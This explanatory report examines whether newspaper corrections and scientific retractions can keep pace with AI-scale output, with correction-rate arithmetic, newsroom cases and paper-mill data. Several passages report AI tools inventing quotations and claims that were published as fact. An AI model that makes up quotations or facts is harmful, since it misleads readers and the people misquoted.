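# Whether corrections, retractions, recalls and patches can keep up with AI-scale output

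## How after-the-fact correction works and what a correction rate measures

After-the-fact correction is the repair of an error once it has reached the public. A newspaper prints a correction, a manufacturer recalls a product, a programmer patches a flaw, and a journal retracts a paper by announcing that readers should no longer rely on it. The practice assumes that an item stays the same long enough for somebody to fix it. National Geographic's *Corrections and Clarifications* lists corrections by issue and page. Under September 2026, the editors note that the image on page 24 shows a mouse retina. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes an error in Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of its search results. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the system gave 1987, but the museum opened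 in May 1986. There is no fixed page to attach a correction to, because the system may write a new answer to each query. Every answer, right or wrong, carries the same line advising people to double-check.

Most correction systems fall somewhere between those two. Eight of them now have to cope with AI: newspaper corrections; retractions of scientific papers; the clean-up of references to nonexistent papers; court sanctions for invented citations; repairs to open-source software by its maintainers, who are often volunteers; the US vulnerability database and the patches that follow from it; product recalls; and errata, the official notices that correct published legal or technical texts. These systems differ greatly in who complains and who can act, but they follow much the same sequence of steps.

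### From error to correction

Software security has the most explicit version of the sequence. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) helps researchers and software companies handle newly found vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists six phases: someone discovers a flaw, someone reports it, an analyst validates the report and ranks it against others, the vendor develops and tests a remedy, the public learns of the flaw, and whoever runs the software installs the remedy. The general pattern also applies outside software. Someone notices an error in print or in use and reports it to a person who can act on it. That person checks the report and then acts, and the correction may or may not reach the people who relied on the error.

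Different people are responsible for different steps, so completing one does not ensure that the next gets done. A vendor can write a perfect patch in a day and still have no way to install it on a customer's machine. Steps can also repeat. CERT/CC points out that each recipient of a report may need to validate it independently, so a single report may need checking several times. Checking includes triage, which means deciding which reported errors are real and which to handle first. Reports that nobody has dealt with yet form the backlog.

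Issuing a correction feels like the end of the job, so it is easy to forget the last step, which is getting the correction to the places the error reached. Newsroom officials at the American radio network NPR conceded, in a column carried by the public radio station KGOU, that too few corrections were broadcast on air, where listeners had heard the mistakes. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) found that copies of errors also remain in the text collections used to train AI models after the errors have been officially corrected.

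### What the count leaves out

The steps multiply. For any batch of published items:

**corrections = items published × share with an error × share of errors detected × share of detected errors acted on**

Detection means that a person or tool has noticed the error. If a reader notices a wrong date and does nothing about it, the error still counts as detected, and the failure to correct it is reflected in the last term. The identity also assumes that every correction addresses a real error, which is almost always true. It doesn't measure whether anyone saw the correction after it was issued.

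It gives two ratios. The *correction rate* is the number of corrections per item published, and it contains the last three terms. *Correction coverage* is the share of all errors that are corrected, which is the product of the last two terms. Any publisher can calculate its correction rate because it knows how many items it has published and how many corrections it has made. Calculating coverage also requires the total number of errors, which nobody knows, although statistical methods can sometimes estimate a range.

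A hypothetical publisher shows how far the two ratios can diverge. It issues 1,000 items, 10% of them flawed, and corrects 20 of the 100 errors. Output then grows to 10,000 items at the same error rate, and the publisher corrects 40 of the 1,000 errors.

| | Before growth | After growth, same error rate | After growth, error rate cut to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items published | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
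| Errors | 100 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Corrections | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Correction rate | 2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Correction coverage | 20% | 4% | 20% |
| Errors left standing | 80 | 960 | 160 |

The correction rate falls from 2% to 0.4%, while coverage falls from 20% to 4% and the number of uncorrected errors rises from 80 to 960. An annual report could present the lower correction rate as a fivefold gain in quality. The last column shows a publisher that really did improve, but an outsider couldn't distinguish between the two grown publishers because both have 10,000 items and 40 corrections.

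People still treat the number of corrections as the number of errors. In 2018 NPR's standards editor set a goal of halving monthly mistakes, when the network was posting about 100 corrections a month, according to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Plan To Reduce NPR Corrections Misses Target* (2018). A newsroom can hit a target like that by making fewer mistakes or by finding fewer. NPR missed it, which at least suggests that nobody was hiding errors. A newspaper editor in charge of corrections told iMediaEthics, a site on journalism ethics, that ten corrections in 400,000 words are not the same as ten in 30,000. Dividing by output accounts for that difference, which is the first term, but it doesn't separate the other three.

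Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, meets this problem with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose retractions cover an unusually narrow range of faults. ACM's papers may contain less misconduct, misconduct may go unnoticed there more often, or ACM may set the bar for acting so high that few cases clear it. Each explanation corresponds to one of the last three terms of the identity. Oppenlaender favours the high bar, partly because ACM itself calls its threshold "extremely high", but grants that bibliometric data alone are not enough to decide between them. The judgement also draws on information from outside the count, namely the publisher's stated policy and the mix of reasons in its retraction notices.

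A rising number of retractions is hard to interpret. Fanelli (2013), in *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign*, argued that retractions had grown because journals had become more willing to retract, and found little evidence that fraud had increased. Fanelli reasoned that if researchers had been getting sloppier, minor corrections should have grown along with retractions, and they had not. More journals had started to retract, while the number of retractions at each retracting journal had barely changed. The argument is good for its period, but it needs to be re-examined before it is applied to a literature that language models help to write. Fanelli's practical advice to be suspicious of journals and fields that hardly ever retract has aged better.

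A case of disease, like an error, is counted only after it has passed through several steps. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) gives a worked example. If 90% of infected people have symptoms, 60% of those see a doctor, and 55% of the cases that doctors see are reported to the authorities, then 1,000 reported cases represent about 3,300 infections. The gap can be much wider. *Estimated Burden of Coccidioidomycosis* (Williams, Benedict and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the true number of symptomatic US cases of valley fever, a fungal lung infection, was 10 to 18 times the reported number in 2019. Surveillance caught about 1 case in 6 in Arizona and California, where the fungus is common, and 1 in 123 in reporting states not known to harbour it. Differences in raw counts between two such states therefore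 reflect the alertness of doctors as much as the amount of illness, and ranking two journals by retractions has the same problem. Williams and colleagues calculated their multipliers by matching laboratory records against official reports and, where no measurements existed, asking experts for their best guesses, but a corrections page provides no comparable data for estimating how many errors were missed.

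A count of retractions also misses any that were published under a milder name, such as "errata". *Misconduct, Marginality and Editorial Practices in Management, Business and Economics Journals* cites an earlier estimate that there are thousands of these.

### Lag and saturation

Correction lag is the time from publication or release to correction. It varies with the kind of notice as well as with diligence. At the New York Times, editor's notes deal with failings such as not asking someone for a response. The *Columbia Journalism Review* reports that these notes, unlike ordinary corrections, can take days or even months to appear.

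When output is growing, lag alone lowers the correction rate. If output doubles every year and corrections arrive a year late, this year's corrections apply to last year's output, which was half the size. Dividing them by this year's output halves the rate, even though the quality of the work and the effort of the corrections desk haven't changed. Average lag can also mislead, because it includes only errors that were corrected. If a desk gave up on its hardest cases, its average lag would fall.

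Saturation is the point at which more errors or reports no longer produce proportionally more corrections. The invented publisher has passed it, since its errors grew tenfold while its corrections only doubled. In real data, saturation would appear as a correction count that stays flat while output climbs, but a steady improvement in quality produces the same pattern. The level at which corrections stop rising depends on how fast reports arrive and how long each one takes to check.

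### Two loads

AI adds load at two places in the sequence, and the effects on the identity differ.

More output is one source of strain on correction systems. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating a task is falling faster than the cost of having a human verify the result, which makes it tempting to release unverified work. Even if the error rate falls, the number of errors can rise. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

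Google's summaries follow the same pattern on a larger scale. Oumi, an AI startup, ran 4,326 searches and found the summaries accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. The Star still estimates that they give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That estimate deserves some suspicion because it applies one benchmark's error rate to all Google searches, and Google objects that the benchmark contains mistakes and does not resemble what people look up. But even a hundredth of that number would be too many for any desk that reads complaints one at a time.

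AI also adds to the load on correction systems by increasing the number of error reports. AI tools can search old and new material for faults, and some of the faults they find are real. CPO Magazine describes public and private organisations preparing for attackers to use AI tools to discover software vulnerabilities at "machine speed", and considering major changes to how they handle reports and repairs. More reports raise the share of errors detected, but whether coverage also rises depends on how the reports are checked.

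The small publisher in the earlier example has 100 errors, and suppose its desk can check 50 reports a year. Readers send 25 reports, of which 20 are right, and the desk corrects all 20 errors. A screening tool run on the archive then produces 500 reports, which include 80 of the 100 real errors and 420 false positives, or sound items wrongly marked as faulty. Detection rises from 20% to 80%. But if the desk checks the reports in no particular order, the 50 it gets through will contain about eight real errors, and coverage will fall from 20% to 8%. Good triage would recover much of the lost coverage, which is why the quality of reports matters at least as much as their number.

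*Flow-by-Flow* is sceptical that AI could also do the checking, because an accountable person must verify the AI's verdicts and that person's time is limited. That seems too strong as a general rule. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, allows for a part of checking that machines can scale up at will and a part that needs human judgement, and only the second part suffers when volume grows. For example, checking whether a cited paper exists is nearly mechanical, but checking whether it supports the sentence that cites it often isn't.

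### Before publication and after

Checking before publication lowers a different term of the identity, the share of published items with an error, so it should also reduce later corrections. *Misconduct, Marginality and Editorial Practices* predicts this effect for software that catches plagiarism before peer review. Good screening is therefore another possible explanation for a falling correction count, and the count alone cannot rule it out.

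Correction is also cheaper than checking before publication, though it lets the error do its harm first. A checker has to look at every item, including the sound ones, while a corrections desk looks only at items that someone has complained about, and readers do the searching for free.

Checks before release also run short of capacity. In one of Gan's illustrations, machines can handle 20% of the checking and human staff have time for half of the rest, so 60% of the output gets checked. If output doubles and staffing stays the same, the checked share falls to 40%. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes how, as the gap between output and checking capacity widens inside an organisation, reviewers may still have to approve work formally but rely on proxy signals and no longer understand what they are approving. Even a check that works may not stop a release. Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*,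 reported that between 68% and 84% of AI-generated podcast scripts failed the Washington Post's internal tests over three rounds. Testers had instructions to fail doubtful scripts, so the true share of bad ones was probably lower. The Post released the product anyway, labelled as a work in progress that could make errors, and left listeners and staff to find the remaining errors.

Political scientists have called after-the-fact responses oversight at least since *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguished police patrols from fire alarms. An overseer on patrol looks for violations, while one relying on fire alarms waits for affected outsiders to complain and then responds. Most correction systems are fire alarms. They repair the record for later readers and warn people who have already relied on the error. They also give authors a reason to take care,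 since a public correction is embarrassing and they can lose their jobs over it.

That deterrent weakens as coverage falls. An author's error has a one-in-five chance of being corrected at 20% coverage, but only a one-in-25 chance at 4%. The deterrent also needs someone to deter. Tani reported that some in the Post's newsroom said the podcast errors would be fireable offences for a human journalist. A script generator can't be fired, so any deterrent has to act on the people who decide to release its work.

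Corrections are also data on what goes wrong. The publisher MDPI's *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026) examines a year of retractions for recurring faults, and reports that the notices vary so much in detail and terminology that they are difficult to analyze systematically. Low coverage makes such data worse as well as scarcer, because the errors people notice and report are unlikely to be typical of the ones they miss.

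## Newspaper corrections and AI-assisted reporting

A newspaper correction usually starts with a message from someone outside the newsroom. The South African publisher Daily Maverick (2026) asks readers to send the article's web address and the exact sentence they believe is wrong. The section editor and the reporter then investigate. If they confirm the error, Daily Maverick publishes a correction everywhere the error appeared, including newsletters, podcasts and social media. It normally doesn't publish a correction notice for typos or grammatical mistakes that don't change the meaning.

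Someone at a newspaper has to decide which complaints deserve a correction. The Guardian's readers' editor considers how much harm the error could do, how prominent the item was and how much the paper's reputation is at risk, among other things, according to iMediaEthics' *What gets a correction?*. Sorting complaints is a lot of work. In the year to March 2015, the paper received nearly 30,000 complaints and published 2,604 corrections, or about one for every 12, according to iMediaEthics' *30,000 complaints to Guardian in 12 months, 2,604 corrections*. People in Britain can also complain to the press regulator IPSO, which received 6,534 complaints and enquiries in 2025, up from 4,879 a year earlier, according to Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors’ Code breaches in 2025*. Of the 2025 total, 5,729 fell outside IPSO's remit and it investigated 555, according to a journalism.co.uk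 summary, *IPSO Annual Report*. Neither account links the rise to AI.

Complaints pile up when nobody is responsible for handling them. In 2009, the Washington Post's ombudsman found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few of them from 2004. Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University of Oregon, describes the backlog in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*. He had already measured how seldom newspapers correct their mistakes.

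### How many flawed stories get corrected

The method goes back to 1936, when Mitchell Charnley asked people cited in 1,000 articles from three local newspapers to look for mistakes. They found mistakes in 46% of the articles. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) describes a much larger study that Maier did in the United States using the same method. The researchers sent each of 4,800 stories from 14 newspapers to one person named in it, and 68% replied. These people reported a factual error, such as a wrong name or date, in 48% of the stories. Including complaints about emphasis or missing information raises the share to about three in five. The most common factual error was misquotation, in 21% of stories. Most of the errors were small, with an average severity of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7.

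Maier then followed ten daily newspapers to see what they corrected. According to a column in Slate, the sample was 3,600 stories, and about 69% of the people contacted replied. They identified 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers published corrections for 23 of those stories, slightly under 2%, and no paper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories. Maier calls this a corrections rate, but it measures correction coverage because it counts only flawed stories.

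Newspapers left most errors uncorrected even when the people quoted complained. Only 130 of those people, about one in ten, said they had told the newspaper, and their complaints produced four corrections, or 3%. The other 1,090 flawed stories produced 19. If everyone had complained and the papers had responded at the same rate, the share of flawed stories corrected would have risen from 2% to about 3%, though four corrections are too few for a precise estimate.

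The study's main weakness is that it relied on complainants to say what was wrong. Porlezza and colleagues cite earlier research in which reporters often insisted that a disputed story was accurate. Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007) explains that Maier limited the problem by counting only "hard" errors, such as names and addresses. Even if half of the 1,220 stories were accurate, fewer than 4% of the rest would have been corrected. The study is also biased toward undercounting errors, because people quoted in a story can check only the parts they know about.

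Many people who noticed a mistake but didn't report it thought it too trivial. Others told Maier that a correction would do little to set the record straight, or feared that the paper would retaliate. They seem to have felt little resentment, since only 3% of the Americans surveyed said they would be reluctant to act as a source again. Reporters also have little incentive to admit mistakes. Porlezza and colleagues compare their position to a prisoner's dilemma, because a reporter who admits every mistake looks worse than colleagues who keep quiet.

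A paper that prints many corrections may simply be trying harder to correct its errors. The New York Times averaged one correction a day in 1982 and nearly nine in 2004. *Slate* attributes the increase to the paper's invitations to complain by email and a toll-free number, which seems more likely than a ninefold decline in accuracy. Maier notes in Nieman Reports that when NPR adopted a more vigorous corrections policy, its corrections page gained nearly as many entries in one month as in the previous two years.

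Researchers have repeated the first half of this work in Europe.

| Survey | Newspapers | Stories assessed | Response | Stories with a factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 3,287 | 68% | 48% |
| Switzerland, 2008 | 5 | 504 | 50% | 60% |
| Italy, 2008 | 5 | 154 | 15% | 52% |

Porlezza and colleagues treat the Italian result as exploratory because so few people replied, and they warn against concluding that Swiss papers are worse than American ones, since Swiss sources may just be stricter. In Ireland in 2009, researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found no errors in 25 of them. Nobody appears to have repeated Maier's tracking of corrections, and Swiss and Italian newspapers had no corrections columns to track. The 2% figure is therefore about two decades old and comes from print dailies, and there is no equivalent for newsrooms that use AI.

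### AI-written text in American newspapers

More is known about how much AI text newspapers publish. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2026) gathered about 186,000 articles that some 1,500 American newspapers put online in the summer of 2025, and ran each one through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, about 9% in all. For articles with the mixed label, a reporter may have asked a chatbot to tidy a finished draft, or may have given it an outline and let it write the story.

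AI use is very uneven. The share was 1.7% at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Russell and colleagues found circulation figures for only about half of the papers, however, and those mostly date from 2019. The share was highest for weather articles, at 27.7%, compared with 4.3% for articles on war and conflict. It was 31% for articles in languages other than English, mainly Spanish. At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, Pangram flagged about 4.5% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles, and guest contributors accounted for much of the difference.

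These findings depend on the detector's accuracy. Pangram's reported false positive rate on news is one in 100,000, but that figure comes from Bradley Emi, a co-author of the audit and one of the two people who introduced the tool. A rival detector, GPTZero, provides some independent support. In a test sample, it agreed with 98% of Pangram's human verdicts and 78% of its AI verdicts. The team also ran Pangram on past articles by ten reporters who had become frequent AI users. It flagged almost nothing they wrote before ChatGPT came out, but 40% of their work in 2025. That increase would be hard to explain by a writing style that merely looks artificial. The overall picture is probably right, even if the 9% figure is off by a point or two.

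Readers can seldom tell which articles were written with AI. Russell and colleagues read 100 articles that the detector Pangram had flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found that five disclosed it. Of the 100 newspapers, 91 had no public policy on AI. Two had banned it outright, but Pangram had flagged articles in both. Disclosure matters for corrections because readers who know that software drafted a story have a reason to check its quotations.

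The July 2026 version of the audit adds the finding that AI-generated articles were 8.2 times more likely than human-written news to contain hallucinated claims, meaning claims the software had made up. If that ratio holds across the whole collection, the 5% that Pangram labelled AI-generated would include nearly half as many articles with invented claims as the 91% that people wrote. Much of the added correction work would fall on small papers, which presumably have the fewest people to answer complaints.

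### How AI errors came to light

Press Gazette, a British trade publication, keeps a public list of cases in which AI use in journalism has gone wrong (Tobitt, 2026, *AI in journalism*). By 13 October 2026 the list had 21 entries for that year, compared with ten for all of 2025. The entries range from a stray paragraph of chatbot text in a Facebook post to almost 100 articles that an Iranian influence operation placed under false names. Many involve fake authors or breaches of a newspaper's AI rules, with no false statement of fact. The count shows that more scandals are reaching the trade press, but it is a poor guide to the number of errors. Pangram flagged about 17,000 articles in American newspapers in one summer, and nobody knows how many of those contain mistakes.

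In one of the 21 cases, the New York Times printed a quotation that the Canadian opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, never said. An AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation. The invented quotation called members of parliament who switch parties "turncoats", a word that was not in the real speech. It was close enough to Poilievre's views that an ordinary reader had little reason to doubt the wording. The Times corrected the article on 1 May 2026, more than two weeks after publication. In an editors' note, reproduced in *Erroneous AI* (Setty, 2026), the newspaper blamed the reporter for not checking the tool's output but did not say who noticed the error.

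The technology site Ars Technica fired a reporter for a similar failure. While ill, the reporter had pasted a blog post into ChatGPT and then published a paraphrase as the blogger's own words. Misquotation was already the most common factual error in Maier's survey, and AI tools have made it easier to commit. The person misquoted would normally be the one to complain, but they have to see the article first. Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, put AI-fabricated quotations into blog posts about journalism, and one of the people he misquoted worked in New York. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) recounts how a Dutch freelancer, Menno van den Bos, got in touch to report the suspect passages.

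Outsiders also found a large share of the other cases. A reader noticed that a New York Times book review resembled one in the Guardian. An AI professor challenged an article in the Australian outlet Crikey. The Mississippi Free Press caught its own fake columnist, but only because the name on the invoice didn't match. Tobitt credits none of the 21 cases to a routine check by the newsroom that published the piece.

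Correction counts miss errors that newspapers delete without notice. The American newspaper chain McClatchy has a tool called the Content Scaling Agent, which rewrites its reporters' stories for different audiences. In April 2026 the Sacramento Bee used it for an article about sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress, and one sentence confused the experiences of different women. The original reporters had reviewed the new version, as company policy requires, but missed the mistake. After somebody noticed it, the paper deleted the line and published no correction, which Setty describes as an apparent violation of McClatchy's policy. A company executive maintained that the article had been factual and that an editor had only found the attribution unclear. Newspapers were quietly deleting mistakes from their websites, a practice journalists call scrubbing, long before they had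 AI. Scrubbing fixes the article but doesn't tell readers who saw the error that it was wrong.

A publisher can also place its AI tools outside newsroom standards, as Politico's editor did. Readers then have no obvious claim to a correction when a tool gets something wrong.

In 2023, critics pointed out factual errors in one of 77 short personal finance articles that the technology site CNET had published. An AI system had drafted the articles from editors' outlines. CNET's staff then checked all 77 and corrected 41 of them, or 53%. Without that review, the public would have known of errors in just one article. The editor-in-chief described only a small number of the corrections as substantial. Others fixed transposed numbers, incomplete company names or vague language.

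The 53% is close to the 48% of stories by people in which Maier's respondents found errors, so it doesn't show that AI writing is especially error-prone. The two methods differ too much for a real comparison, and CNET had no reason to review the other 99% of its output in the same way. The big difference is that CNET corrected every article in which it found a fault, whereas Maier's newspapers corrected one in fifty of their flawed stories.

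Other full reviews have had similar results. Business Insider took down two essays by a contributor with a false identity, looked further and eventually removed 38. Van den Bos checked 53 of Vandermeersch's posts and found unverifiable quotations in 15. Vandermeersch had noticed the problem in two articles months earlier and left them uncorrected. Ars Technica, however, reviewed its reporter's recent work and found nothing else. A newsroom that waits for complaints can't know whether a problem is isolated without checking everything, or at least a random sample.

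Many of the publications on Tobitt's list removed articles instead of correcting them, which is quicker but gives readers less information. The journal Science took three months to discover that an impostor had written one of its news stories, and removed the story although the editors had so far identified no specific errors. The Florida weekly that ran one of the Iranian columns has taken it down, but another Florida title still had the same article online in October.

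Articles that stay up can also help an impostor get published elsewhere. The Canadian magazine Policy Options accepted a piece from an apparently AI-generated writer partly because other Canadian outlets had published that writer. Its editor called this a "trust cascade", in which each publication serves as a credential for the next.

### Answers that only one person sees

All these errors at least appeared in public, but more and more people get news from AI assistants, which write a separate answer for each user. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran the largest test of such answers. For the study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, and professional journalists assessed the answers.

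They judged more than 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45%. Sourcing was the weakest point, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. When minor faults are included, 81% of answers had some problem, according to Pew Research Center's *AI assistants often misrepresent news content*. The 20% is a better figure than the 45% to compare with a newspaper's factual errors, but it counts only major faults, so it isn't equivalent to Maier's 48% either.

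The assistants were already improving. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% in the EBU's. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the EBU study's numbers are best read as a record of 2025. The EBU's members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, but no repeat seems to have appeared in 2026.

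Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports on a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They built queries around false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than ordinary search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that get their facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so can lend conspiracy theories some legitimacy. A corrections desk would struggle with this failure even in print, because there may be no false sentence to correct.

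Errors in an AI assistant's private answers are less likely to be noticed in the first place. A newspaper story has many readers, including a few who know more about the subject than the reporter did, while an assistant's answer has one reader, who asked because they didn't know. If the assistant misquotes a politician to a student in another city, the politician will never hear of it. Still, Russell and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 49% of Americans who get news from AI assistants reported having come across inaccurate information. Checking is less common. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links.

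A user who spots an error can complain to the company, but as with Google's summaries, there is no fixed page to correct, and the next person to ask may get a different answer. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a benchmark report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, refers to this instability in its title. The company can change its model or search system to make the mistake rarer, which helps later users, but those who received the wrong answer are usually not told.

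Outsiders can't keep count of AI assistants' errors either. Indicator's *35 notable AI fails from 2025* recalls that bloggers have collected newspaper errors since at least 2004, when Craig Silverman started Regret the Error. They could do so because the mistakes and corrections were in print for anyone to find. With AI assistants, the companies hold the records of the answers users received. Full Fact started its benchmark because no independent, public-interest body was systematically checking the accuracy of these services. Such a benchmark can estimate how often an assistant is wrong, but it relies on its own test questions and doesn't capture the answers that misled real users, which remain in their private chat histories.

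## Retraction of scientific papers

A scientific paper, unlike a chatbot's answer, stays in one place, and anyone who doubts it can point to the exact figure or sentence. Science also keeps an unusually good public record of its corrections. Retraction Watch, a news site that reports on faulty research, runs a database that held over 64,000 retractions in May 2026. By November the site put the total at over 68,000. Organised fraud was flooding journals some years before chatbots could write a paper, so the record shows how a correction system copes with mass production.

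### From complaint to notice

A retraction usually starts with a complaint to the journal. The editor decides whether the concern is credible and asks the authors to explain themselves, often by sending their original data. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* points out that the data for older papers may no longer exist. If the editor suspects misconduct, the authors' university may also investigate, and it has to work out who was to blame and whether they acted deliberately.

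The journal's question, whether readers can still rely on the paper, is easier to answer. The US National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* recommends that journals and universities run separate inquiries but share their findings. In its ideal timetable, the journal assesses the concern within 4 weeks. By week 12, the journal has published at least an interim notice or is settling the outcome, and most cases are over by week 25.

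JAMS's *Ethical Guidelines for Article Retractions* advises editors that a correction is enough if only a small part of the paper is wrong and the main findings still hold. An expression of concern warns readers while the evidence is inconclusive or an investigation is running. A retraction is the most serious of the three, although the paper normally stays online with a notice attached.

Most large publishers belong to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which updated its retraction guidelines in 2025. The grounds for retraction now include fictitious authorship, undisclosed use of AI and the involvement of a paper mill, a business that sells made-to-order papers, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. A journal can therefore retract a paper because of how it was produced, even if nobody has shown that any of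 its findings are false. COPE set no deadline, but the trade digest Knowledgespeak reports that it tells editors not to wait for a university's verdict or for uncooperative authors.

Retraction can be very slow. Retraction Watch reported that a BMJ Group journal retracted a paper on stents in 2026, nine years after a journalist had raised concerns. It also reported that Elsevier took more than a year to say that it would "soon investigate" two papers by the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini, and that a computer science society created a new post to deal with its backlog of cases. A watchdog tends to pick out the worst delays, so these cases don't show how long a typical complaint takes.

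Volunteers, often called sleuths, do much of the detection. Many post what they find on PubPeer, a website where people had commented on about 105,000 published papers by early 2024. Bradford reports in *Rising Retraction Rates* that Jennifer Byrne, a cancer researcher at the University of Sydney, became a sleuth after noticing papers by apparently unrelated teams that linked the same gene to several cancers and had almost the same structure. Byrne and Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, told Bradford that publishers don't always respond to sleuths' reports. Sleuths also face lawsuits. In 2026, a Swiss court cleared one of defamation and awarded him his legal costs.

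Journals often don't retract papers even after someone finds problems in them. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (PNAS, 2025), Richardson, Hong and colleagues examined 2,213 papers that volunteers on PubPeer had linked through duplicated images. If the same image appears in supposedly different experiments, the studies can't have happened as described. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of these papers. Richardson and colleagues want people with no stake in the outcome to take over detection, investigation and punishment, as separate jobs, because both journals and universities have reasons to ignore problems.

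Software can widen the search, but the signals it uses can be weak. In *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, Mohasel Arjomandi (2026) tested whether citing work that journals had already retracted predicts retraction, using 10.5 million biomedical papers. Journals later retracted papers that cited such work about three times as often as other papers from the same journal and year. Yet they retracted only nine of the 1,000 papers with the most such references over the next 33 months, and 84% of all the papers they retracted cited no retracted work. The test may undervalue the signal because it treats suspicious papers that nobody has investigated as sound.

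### How many papers journals retract

The Retraction Watch database also contains corrections and expressions of concern, and some papers have more than one record. Mohasel Arjomandi found 62,735 distinct retracted papers among the 73,519 records in a copy from October 2026. Journals first retracted 13,210 of them in 2023, the most in any year up to then. *Mapping Academic Integrity* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used a different database and counted over 14,000 retraction notices in 2023, over 10,000 in 2024 and over 9,000 in 2025.

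These are still small numbers beside the size of the literature. Journals have retracted about 12 of every 10,000 papers published between 2000 and 2024, according to Zhou and colleagues. For papers published in 2022, the figure is about 43. Fields differ greatly:

| Field | Retractions per 10,000 papers, 2000–2024 |
|---|---|
| Physics | 3.5 |
| All fields | 11.8 |
| Clinical and life sciences | 14.7 |
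| Electrical engineering, electronics and computer science | 34.0 |

Most of the variation is lost even in these averages. In human-computer interaction, a branch of computer science, the retraction rate is about 900 per 10,000, or 9%. Within that branch, journals have retracted roughly a third of papers on AI-enhanced learning, almost 300 times the global average rate. Honest mistakes could hardly explain a rate that high. Zhou and colleagues also found that unusually high rates often coincide with rapid growth in a field's output.

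### Paper mills and mass retractions

Paper mills sell places on a paper's list of authors. They can produce papers quickly by reusing images and templates, but they need journals to accept them, and cooperative editors help. Richardson and colleagues identified 45 editors at the journal PLOS ONE with suspicious patterns, such as accepting far more papers that were later retracted than chance would explain. These 45 made up 0.25% of the journal's editors and handled 1.3% of its articles, but 30.2% of the articles it retracted. More than half of them had also written papers that PLOS ONE retracted.

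When a publisher discovers such an arrangement, it can retract everything connected with it. Mohasel Arjomandi counted 246 retractions due to paper mills in 2020 and 6,782 in 2023, about half of all retractions that year. Much of the 2023 peak came from Hindawi, after Wiley, a larger publisher, bought it and investigated. Oppenlaender compared ten publishers and found that Hindawi had retracted 11,486 papers, about 3% of everything it had published and a quarter of all retractions in the comparison.

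The annual number of retractions therefore spikes whenever a publisher retracts a large batch. An earlier spike, around 2010, consists almost entirely of conference papers that the engineering society IEEE retracted. In 2023, for the first time since then, most retractions came in batches of more than ten issued by the same journal on the same day. Adya Misra, who manages research integrity at Sage, described bulk retractions as increasingly common in *The Silver Lining in Bulk Retractions* (2023). Retraction Watch reported 1,400 retractions in one day in 2026.

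A batch of retractions can easily distort a trend. Mohasel Arjomandi counted 4,323 biomedical retractions between February 2024 and October 2026. Starting the count four months earlier, to include the end of the 2023 wave, raised the total to 7,578. The wave also changed which journals looked risky. A journal's past retraction rate had predicted later retractions fairly well, but after the wave it was almost useless. Only one of the 1,000 papers it ranked as most suspect was later retracted.

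Correcting papers in batches takes less work per paper, because evidence of a corrupt editor or a fake reviewer can apply to hundreds of papers at once. Publishers have been slow to admit this. Richardson (2025) writes in *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* that when sleuths report a group of related papers, publishers tend to reply that they will judge each one on its own merits, even though most retractions now arrive in groups. Recent retraction totals are smaller, but paper mills and similar fraud still dominate them. MDPI's *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* attributes 43% of 2025's retractions to paper mills or compromised peer review and another 23% to improper citations, including some references to works that don't exist.

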